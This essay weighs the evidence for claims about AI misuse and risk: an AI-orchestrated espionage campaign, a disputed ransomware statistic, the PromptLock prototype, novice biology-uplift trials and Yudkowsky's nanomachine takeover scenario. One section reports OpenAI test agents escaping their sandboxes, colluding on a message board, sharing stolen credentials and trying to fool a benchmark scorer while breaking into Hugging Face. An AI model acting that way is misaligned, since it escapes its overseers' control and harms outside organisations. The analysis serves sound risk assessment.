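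The security company Volexity had run into this difficulty a month earlier, when it published a report, including indicators, on another group. According to The Stack, Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it. Volexity based its judgment on the pace and variety of the campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic had much stronger evidence in the prompts themselves, but only Anthropic could see them.

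The link to China is less certain than the use of Claude. Klein cites overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and says the targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice, and wondered whether the group wanted to be seen.

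Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic has commercial reasons to emphasise what its models can do. But inventing an attack would have been a serious risk, because the company says it notified the authorities and the affected organisations. Its incentives are a better reason to doubt the 80 to 90% figure than to doubt that the campaign happened.

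MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, later added an entry on the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. The entry restates Anthropic's account as more than two dozen standard techniques, which is useful to defenders and supplies one of the things djnn had found missing. But it cites the same source for every technique and follows Anthropic's wording closely. MITRE would probably have written much the same entry if Anthropic had got some details wrong, so the entry adds almost no evidence for those details (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

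The catalogue is more cautious than Anthropic about the group's link to China, which it describes as "likely". But its summary of the attacks is less careful, as it describes Claude performing every stage, including removing data, at about 30 organisations.

### How a paper arrived at 80.83%

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware attacks it reported for 2023 and 2024, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. Two of its four authors worked at MIT Sloan and the other two at Safe Security, which sells AI-based tools for assessing cyber risk.

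They labelled eight groups as AI-enabled, and those groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,272. They therefore counted every attack by a labelled group, whether or not anyone had found signs of AI in it.

| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV and BlackBasta | 344 | CISA advisories |
| Akira | 314 | Article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
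| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of detecting the group |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on an allegedly AI-powered group |

(The paper gives ALPHV and BlackBasta 155 and 189 attacks in one place and the reverse in another, so the table combines them.)

The figure of 2,811, which the paper gives as the total of all recorded attacks over two years, appears to count only ten groups' attacks in 2024. A later table lists attacks by those ten groups in each year, and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. Play and Medusa, the two groups missing from the list of eight, account for the other 539 attacks. The paper calls all ten groups "AI-associated", so it could as easily have reported 100%, and neither percentage describes ransomware attacks as a whole.

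The labels had little support either. CISA advisories are the source for four groups that account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks labelled as using AI, and Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, found that none of the cited advisories mention AI. CISA would have issued the same warning about LockBit whether or not the group used AI, so the advisory has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the prior. The article on Akira contains a prediction about 2025, which is later than the attacks counted here. The only remaining group is FunkSec, with 74 attacks, or 2.6% of all attacks in the dataset.

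Even if the labels were accurate, they would not justify the percentage. If all eight groups used AI, but only in a tenth of their attacks, then 227 of the 2,811 attacks (8%) would have involved AI.

Siegel and colleagues also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and objected to its claim that the ransomware group REvil used AI to set its ransom demands.

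By then the number had spread. The paper sometimes described the attacks as the work of groups that use AI and sometimes as attacks that AI "drives", and the trade press used the more dramatic version. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI had powered 80.83% of the incidents and that the finding came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

After the criticism, MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports. Techzine adds that the school gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Siegel said the main points were that ransomware groups are using AI more, that somebody should find a way to measure this and that companies can prepare. Those points are quite believable, but they don't depend on the 80% figure.

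The critics relied mostly on their own experience. Beaumont said he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and other ransomware investigators agreed. Gooding also cites the European Union's cybersecurity agency, whose 2025 report described AI-written phishing emails, cloned voices and laboratory demonstrations, but no wave of AI-driven ransomware. These accounts are strong evidence against the paper's claim that AI was automating entire attacks, because investigators would probably notice at least some of those. They are weaker evidence against occasional help from AI, since a phishing email polished by a model may look like any other.

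### PromptLock

In late August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program sends fixed prompts to one of OpenAI's open-weight models and runs the scripts the model writes. These scripts list the victim's files, inspect them, copy some of them out and encrypt them.

ESET had found samples of PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. ESET (2025) said it had not seen the program in any actual attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. Its press release still called the threat "very real". Tom's Hardware later wrote, in *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*, that ESET had claimed to find the program "in the wild".

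The program came from New York University. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that the doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues built it to show that language models could carry out a whole ransomware attack. The team uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, where ESET's researchers found it. ESET updated its post on 3 September but still described the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

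A file on VirusTotal shows that somebody wrote a program, but it is weak evidence of whether a criminal or a researcher wrote it, because both upload programs there, as do victims. The absence of any victim made it more likely that a researcher had written this one, and ESET weighed that correctly in its technical post.

The prototype is good evidence for the narrower claim that an AI system can go from exploring a machine to writing a ransom note under controlled conditions. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the university team's paper, reports that the prototype could do this even with modest open-weight models. It had no means of staying on a machine, moving to others or using advanced methods to avoid detection, all of which an attacker inside a company network would often need.

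By August 2025, a criminal had already used Claude to develop and distribute several versions of ransomware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's account of an Anthropic report from that month. Claude helped write that malware, whereas PromptLock calls a model during the attack. JADEPUFFER was reported in 2026 as a case of fully autonomous ransomware, but the account by the software company SoftwareSeni is weak evidence for such a strong claim.

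### Possible, done once and common

PromptLock showed that AI-run ransomware was possible. If Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is right, somebody has run a largely automated espionage campaign at least once. The MIT paper claimed that AI-driven attacks were common. Goldstein and Sastry's category of observed use covers the last two claims, but they need separate priors because it can be almost certain that an attack has happened at least once and still very unlikely that such attacks are common.

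Suppose that each ransomware attack has a 0.1% chance of being one that AI ran, independently of the others. Among 2,811 attacks, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁸¹¹ ≈ 94%

Someone could therefore be confident that it had happened and still expect to find it in only one attack out of a thousand. A confirmed case would establish that it had happened but would barely change an estimate of how often it happens.

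To show that something is common, researchers need to define it and take a fair sample. If investigators examined 100 randomly chosen attacks and found that AI had played a defined part in 80, the true share would probably lie between about 71% and 87%. That would be far better evidence than 2,811 attacks sorted by the attacking group's name.

Such a study would be hard to do. Investigators see victims' systems but seldom the attackers' prompts. Companies such as Anthropic see prompts, but only on their own services. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company has a log. Estimates from either group would therefore miss some cases, and nobody had a good measurement of the share in 2025.

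### Intrusions by the laboratories' own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got from their isolated test machines to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they exploited flaws unknown to its developers, whereas GTG-1002 had chosen its targets and relied on common tools.

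The evidence is also much better. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, so the target and the agents' operator had each recorded the event before either knew of the other's part. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face has since published its own technical account. GTG-1002's victims have published nothing comparable.

OpenAI then let in outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

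The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Their independence was limited because OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they said the report noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

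*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also got into other outside companies' systems, and that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. That summer, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests.

Someone who hears that an AI agent has broken into a real company can now compare the claim with documented intrusions by agents from more than one laboratory, and should ask for less evidence than in 2025. One of the three investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her, so even specialists may have given such attacks too low a probability.

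The new cases are much less useful for estimating how often criminals use AI, because they happened in laboratories' own tests of powerful models with reduced safeguards. Most criminals have neither the models nor the computing power. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face count as roughly one precedent in a base rate, because they shared a message board, passed each other instructions and stolen credentials, and worked towards the same goal.

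## AI help for novices in biology: strong parts, an unproven whole

Some biosecurity researchers fear that language models will let people without training carry out dangerous laboratory work, such as making a virus. The model supplies knowledge, but a person has to put the parts together by asking the right questions, noticing wrong answers and doing the work by hand. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they already had, mainly the internet.

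By 2025 models had become so good at answering virology questions that several developers added safeguards as a precaution. The evidence that novices can turn those answers into laboratory results is much weaker.

### A written test of laboratory troubleshooting

The best-known evidence about the models' knowledge comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profit SecureBio released in 2025. It tests the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models score between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

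The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, so it measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm. Scores also depend on which questions a developer uses. Beam's developers ran only the 107 questions that need no images, out of 279 in the version they describe.

The experts' low score is a reason to be careful with the comparison. Virologists who average 22% can still do virology, so the test doesn't measure most of what makes them competent in a laboratory. A model that scores 61% may therefore not be a better guide to the whole job, even though it answers far more of the questions correctly.

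Novices with AI help also do worse than the models do alone. In a study that Scale AI's research division published in February 2026, they scored 28% on the VCT, which is above the experts' average but about half what the latest models score by themselves. Even so, across eight sets of computer-based tasks, AI-assisted novices were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

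### Tacit knowledge

Written answers can't teach everything a laboratory worker needs, because some of it is tacit knowledge, which people have trouble writing down or teaching. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, physical skill such as muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team.

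The VCT partly covers expert judgement, since its questions are about problems that textbooks tend to omit. It can't test whether somebody has steady hands. It also can't test whether they would notice that a sample looks wrong, because the question's writer has already picked out the relevant facts. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly says that benchmarks built from images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results. In November 2026, the company released 100 tasks based on raw experimental data to address this.

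Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, think people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and in weeks without one, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that somebody with harmful aims may need only the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and high-school students enter competitions in genetic engineering.

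But most of those students had teachers, so their success is little evidence of what a person could do alone with on-screen instructions. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. He and SecureBio disagree about how much of the work requires the kind of judgement that takes a long time to acquire, and neither counting degrees nor giving a written test can settle that.

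### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical test of the claim. The team, mostly from the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

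Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

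The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%).

The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six fewer days. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend. That seems fair for the early stages, but the results are far from showing that AI enables novices to complete the whole process.

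The cell culture result partly supports Jia and colleagues. Experts had expected the task to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to do it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it.

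Even this trial was not an end-to-end test. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and let participants do each task separately, so nobody had to carry their own results from one stage to the next. A novice who had to set up a laboratory and complete the whole process would probably succeed less often in eight weeks, though a determined one might keep trying for much longer.

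### How much nine completions can show

As a quick check on whether AI doubled the completion rate, suppose the internet group's 6.6% is the true rate without AI. The AI group's four completions out of 77 are then 13 times more probable if AI gave no help than if it raised the rate to 13.2%. That would be fairly strong evidence against doubling.

But the internet group's rate is uncertain because it rests on only five completions. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. If it was 3%, doubling it would give 6%, and the AI group's four completions would be about as many as expected.

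There is a way to avoid assuming any particular rate. Nine people completed the core tasks in all, and the two groups were nearly the same size. If AI gave no help, each completion was about equally likely to fall in either group. If AI doubled the rate, each had a two-in-three chance of falling in the AI group. The likelihood ratio for a split of four and five is therefore

(1/2)⁹ / [(2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵] ≈ 2.4

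in favour of no help. A reader who started with even odds between the two possibilities should now give no help a probability of about 71%. Treating every possible control rate as equally likely beforehand, and averaging over them, gives a ratio of about 4 and a probability of about 80%. Either way, the trial's main result should move the reader only modestly.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that, at the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for rates of about 19% and 40%.

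After seeing the results, they pooled the data from all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. For a typical task of this kind, AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. As a ratio, 1.4 is almost exactly halfway between 1 and 2, so the pooled estimate barely favours either possibility. (It also can't count as a second, independent piece of evidence, because it comes from the same people.)

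The trial is much more informative about large effects. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. If that were the true rate, the chance of four or fewer completions among 77 people would be about one in a million. The data also make it unlikely that AI raised the completion rate by more than about 7 percentage points. The trial is therefore a reason to worry much less that mid-2025 models would let a large share of novices do this work, even though it can't distinguish no help from a doubling of the completion rate.

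### Unskilled hands or bad advice

In November 2026, a team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found it only partly true that the models knew enough and the novices lacked hands-on skill. The paper looked at the cloning task, where participants first had to choose the right materials and method from what the organisers offered, a reasoning problem that needs no laboratory skill.

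Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, so 44 people seemed to have had the right plan but failed at the lab work, a success rate of 21% at the hands-on stage. But many of the 56 had requested several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at that stage could have been as high as 41%.

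If the models had put all 60 people on the right track, and all had been as skilled in the laboratory as those 29, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who saw through bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, a large part of the failure came from the models' answers, the component that had seemed strongest. The models did well on expert-written questions but often gave wrong answers when novices asked in their own words.

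Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly worded questions better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but this is again evidence about the quality of the advice, not about what people would achieve with it.

As of early November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), calls for such trials about every six months and puts the cost of the first at $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, so the results of such trials always describe models that developers have already replaced. The organiser also warns that trials may understate what a model can contribute, because people are slow to learn how to use it. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. But people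 who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more practice might not have helped much.

### How forecasters combined the test and the trial

Before the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters how AI capabilities would affect biological risk. In that study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT.

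Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' estimates then implied a fivefold increase in risk.

There are reasons not to take these estimates so literally. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a living influenza virus. That is lower than the median estimate for a high score on a written test, though it is hard to see why the synthesis should be less alarming. The difference is small enough that it could be noise, but the experts may also have assumed that by the time a model matched top virologists, AI would have advanced much further in every respect. The score came five years early, without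 those other advances.

A second survey supports this reading. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before they knew the trial's results and months after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The respondents were not those of the first survey, and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, but the predicted jump to 1.5% did not appear. Individual estimates varied enormously, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%.

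The same people forecast the trial:

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, came closest to the actual rates. Virologists were furthest away, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But virologists expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, a ratio of 1.3, which matches Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core tasks. They seem to have misjudged novices more than they misjudged the models.

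After learning the results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small decrease is about right, because the trial ruled out a large effect of the 2025 models but not a moderate one, and it could not measure the effect of 2028 models. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median respondent would raise their estimate to 0.7%.

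They expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. That estimate now looks somewhat low, because Rodriguez and colleagues trace many of the failures to mistakes that newer models no longer make.

### The record of past attempts

Past attempts to use biological weapons offer another basis for a prior. Few groups have tried, and most failed. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its biological attacks had no known victims, and it later killed people in Tokyo with a chemical weapon. In 1984, members of a religious community in Oregon contaminated restaurant food and made 751 people ill, none of whom died. Letters sent through the American post in 2001 killed five people. The FBI attributed them to a scientist at an army laboratory, though some still dispute this. None of these attacks caused an epidemic.

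GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert estimates to calculate the risk from lone attackers. It puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.15%. That chance might rise to 1.0% if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack.

We can't distinguish those two rates using history alone, because fifty years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 93% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. The rates differ almost entirely because of assumptions about what AI would change. The trial is relevant to one of these assumptions, because its data are inconsistent with a rise of 10 percentage points for mid-2025 models on tasks easier than the ones GovAI has in mind.

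People who think the old record no longer applies argue that past attackers failed because expertise was scarce. If AI makes expertise easier to get, more people can try and each has a better chance of success, so an estimate based on past failures would understate the risk.

Aum Shinrikyo fits this argument poorly, since it had educated members and failed anyway. The ease of learning basic laboratory skills, which Jia and colleagues offer as a reason for concern, is also partly reassuring, because many thousands of people learn those skills every year and hardly any have attempted an attack. In the trial, one novice in 15 completed the core tasks using only the internet. If so many people already have some of the necessary ability, a lack of willing attackers has probably prevented more attacks than a lack of skill, and AI advice does not obviously change how many people want to do harm.

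The past record is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a tentative one. Even a small number of willing people would matter if AI raised their chance of success from almost nothing to a few per cent, and three or four historical cases can't show what their chance was without AI. If the FBI was right about the letters, the record also suggests that trained people deserve more attention than novices, but the trial did not include trained people. According to METR's post, studies of how AI helps teams of experts are essential but will be substantially harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

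## Diamond nanomachines: a capability whose parts have not been built

Virologists already make viruses in laboratories, so the open question is whether novices could too. But nobody has ever made the microscopic, self-copying machines of diamond-like material in Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known example of an AI takeover.

Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that AI could wipe out humanity, describes diamond nanomachines in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In his scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds the machinery that builds "diamondoid bacteria". These multiply using sunlight and the elements in air, spread around the world, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once.

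The example illustrates the wider claim that a sufficiently capable mind with some channel to the outside world would find a way to stop depending on humans and overpower them. That could be true even if diamond machines are impossible. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to their argument, and the book's takeover story doesn't use it. The two claims therefore need separate priors, and the wider one must be at least as probable because it covers takeover by any route, including diamond machines.

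### Building by position

Ordinary chemistry mixes molecules and lets them collide at random until some react. In mechanosynthesis, a tool carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and presses it there until a bond forms. The tool holds an atom by a chemical bond, so it can't simply let go. It has to pull away, and the method works only if that bond breaks instead of the new one. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the computational physicist titotal (2023) compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the foundation and ripping your hand away.

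In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler designed parts for machines built this way, such as a gear of about 3,500 atoms and a computer made of sliding diamond rods, and used known physics to work out how they would perform. According to a review of the field by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he calculated that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second and that a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

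A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each device placed one atom per operation and performed a million operations a second, assembling a kilogram in under three hours would take about five quadrillion devices. Nobody could make that many by hand, so factories would have to be able to build more factories. Drexler expected them to double their capacity in under three hours too.

Drexler's estimates were deliberately conservative. He chose rods over electronics because they were easier to analyse, and he thought a robot arm would need millions of atoms, when a later design needed only 2,596 on paper. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat *Nanosystems* as a lower bound on what technology can achieve. But the bound applies only to how well the machines would perform once built. It doesn't tell us how likely anyone is to build them, because calculating that a gear would turn doesn't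 provide a way to make it.

Yudkowsky's machines are also more ambitious than Drexler's factories, which would stay in one place and run on prepared materials. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler considers his analysis of small, mobile assemblers more uncertain than his analysis of factories.

### Fingers, enzymes and water

Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his 2001 verdict: "Self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world." Smalley argued that controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, and that there isn't room for all the "fat fingers" needed to do so. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, because atoms would bond to whatever was moving them.

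Drexler replied in an open letter, published by the Foresight Institute, that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that make proteins) do precise chemistry without them, and his machines would likewise only position reactive molecules. In the final exchange, C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate* (2003), Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that enzymes need water, which limits what they can make. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices, without enzymes.

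Drexler was right about the fingers, but neither man had an example of what Drexler was proposing. Enzymes show that precise chemistry is possible in water, and Drexler wanted to do it without water. Stickiness also remained a problem in another form, because a tool still has to release the atoms it carries. In one early simulation, a tool failed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

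In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's proposals at the request of Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, the council's committee found no specific flaw in his calculations but would not rely on them. It concluded that the speeds, error rates and range of reactions such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments. That still seems the right way to treat a design that exists only on paper, since reviewers can't check steps the designer didn't think of.

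### What laboratories have done

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who had built on Drexler's work, started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They planned to have working diamond mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and mass parallel operation by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost everyone involved was a theorist. The one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. Diamond is so hard that a microscope tip damaged by touching it is slow to repair. The team switched to silicon, and the collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing an atom on diamond.

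Freitas and Merkle are now among the scientists at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that has made much more progress. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally has a sharp metal tip whose exact shape nobody knows, which makes its chemistry unpredictable. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the arrangement. They stood identical tool molecules upright on a surface and moved a flat silicon chip over them. Each molecule has a structure known in advance, produces an image of the chip and can react with it.

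The company described two further sets of experiments in 2026. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing carbon on silicon coated with a protective layer of hydrogen, after removing the hydrogen from the exact spots chosen for the carbon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on bare silicon.

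| Operation | Surface | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | Hydrogen-coated silicon, prepared spot | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | Bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Extend the second of two neighbouring pairs into a four-atom chain | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 27 of 32 | 84% |
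| Remove one silicon atom, with a redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 163 of 163 | 100% |

In 2023, titotal correctly wrote that depositing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. It has since been done on silicon, but not on diamond. Cowie and colleagues have arranged nine carbon pairs in an X. They can also build two four-atom chains side by side in four steps, and at their measured rates the whole sequence should work about 70% of the time.

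This is real evidence that mechanosynthesis works, although it all comes from one company's preprints. The technique is still far from producing a machine. If Drexler's gear took 1,750 placements of two atoms each and mistakes could not be corrected, an even chance of finishing it would require a failure rate of about 1 in 2,500 per placement, compared with about 1 in 15 now. Correcting errors would make the task easier, and Blue and colleagues have begun to do this by removing stray silicon atoms left by an earlier step.

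The experiments also depend on many things that the tools can't make. They take place in a vacuum, mostly at four degrees above absolute zero, and a large microscope does the positioning. Chemists synthesise the tool molecules by ordinary methods, and each molecule delivers its carbon only once. The carbon-placing tool contains germanium and iodine, which a machine that used only air and sunlight would have trouble obtaining.

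### What living cells prove

Algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes can build almost any protein, given the right instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares offer algae as an existence proof, and algae do prove part of the claim. They show that self-copying molecular machines and programmable factories at that scale are possible, and they are better evidence for both points than anything in *Nanosystems*.

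But cells work in water and rely on proteins, which fold under forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Because these forces are weak, an enzyme can hold a molecule loosely and then release it. The surrounding water brings new parts and carries finished ones away. A diamond machine in a vacuum or in air would have to move every part itself and break a strong bond each time it put one down. Its strong bonds would make it tough but also hard to assemble, so the success of cells is little evidence of whether it could copy itself.

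Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution would not have produced diamond nanomachines even if they were possible. Evolution proceeds by small changes that each have to be useful, and an arm for placing atoms is useless until it is complete. This is a good reason to treat the absence of diamond organisms as almost no evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Wood and bone are more relevant, since they show that proteins can make strong materials that aren't protein. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a path from ribosomes to tools that handle individual atoms. However, cells grow these materials in bulk without controlling where each atom goes, and no organism has gone on to make such tools. The physicist Richard Jones, whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, doubts that soft, protein-like systems could be used to develop hard ones.

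### A chain with unknown links

Arguments from physical possibility have sometimes held up. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, and pointed to DNA as proof that matter can store information even more densely. Computers have moved a long way in that direction, but by Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, a modern two-terabyte memory card still stores data at about 1/6,000 the density of Feynman's cube. His argument was correct about what physics allows, but it did not show when, or whether, engineers would reach that density.

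Supporters of nanotechnology were less accurate when they gave dates. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated that it would arrive in 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010.

If physics allows a machine, the probability that somebody will build it could still be anything above zero, however small. One would normally narrow that down by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying, as the reactor analysts did. Companies already make DNA and proteins to order, so the first step in Yudkowsky's scenario is easy. Designing the proteins has become easier too. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the way proteins fold. The AI system AlphaFold 2 has since largely done so.

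After that, the proteins would have to assemble themselves into a working factory. The factory would have to make stiff parts that function without water, and those parts would have to place atoms with very few errors. The resulting machine would have to contain everything it needs to copy itself, and then copy itself outdoors. Nobody has measured a success rate for any of these five steps. If each step had a 90% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of completing all five would be 59%. At 50% each it would be 3%, and at 10% each it would be 1 in 100,000. The CBN results are some evidence for one step, but they come from different materials under much easier conditions, so we can't use them to choose between these figures.

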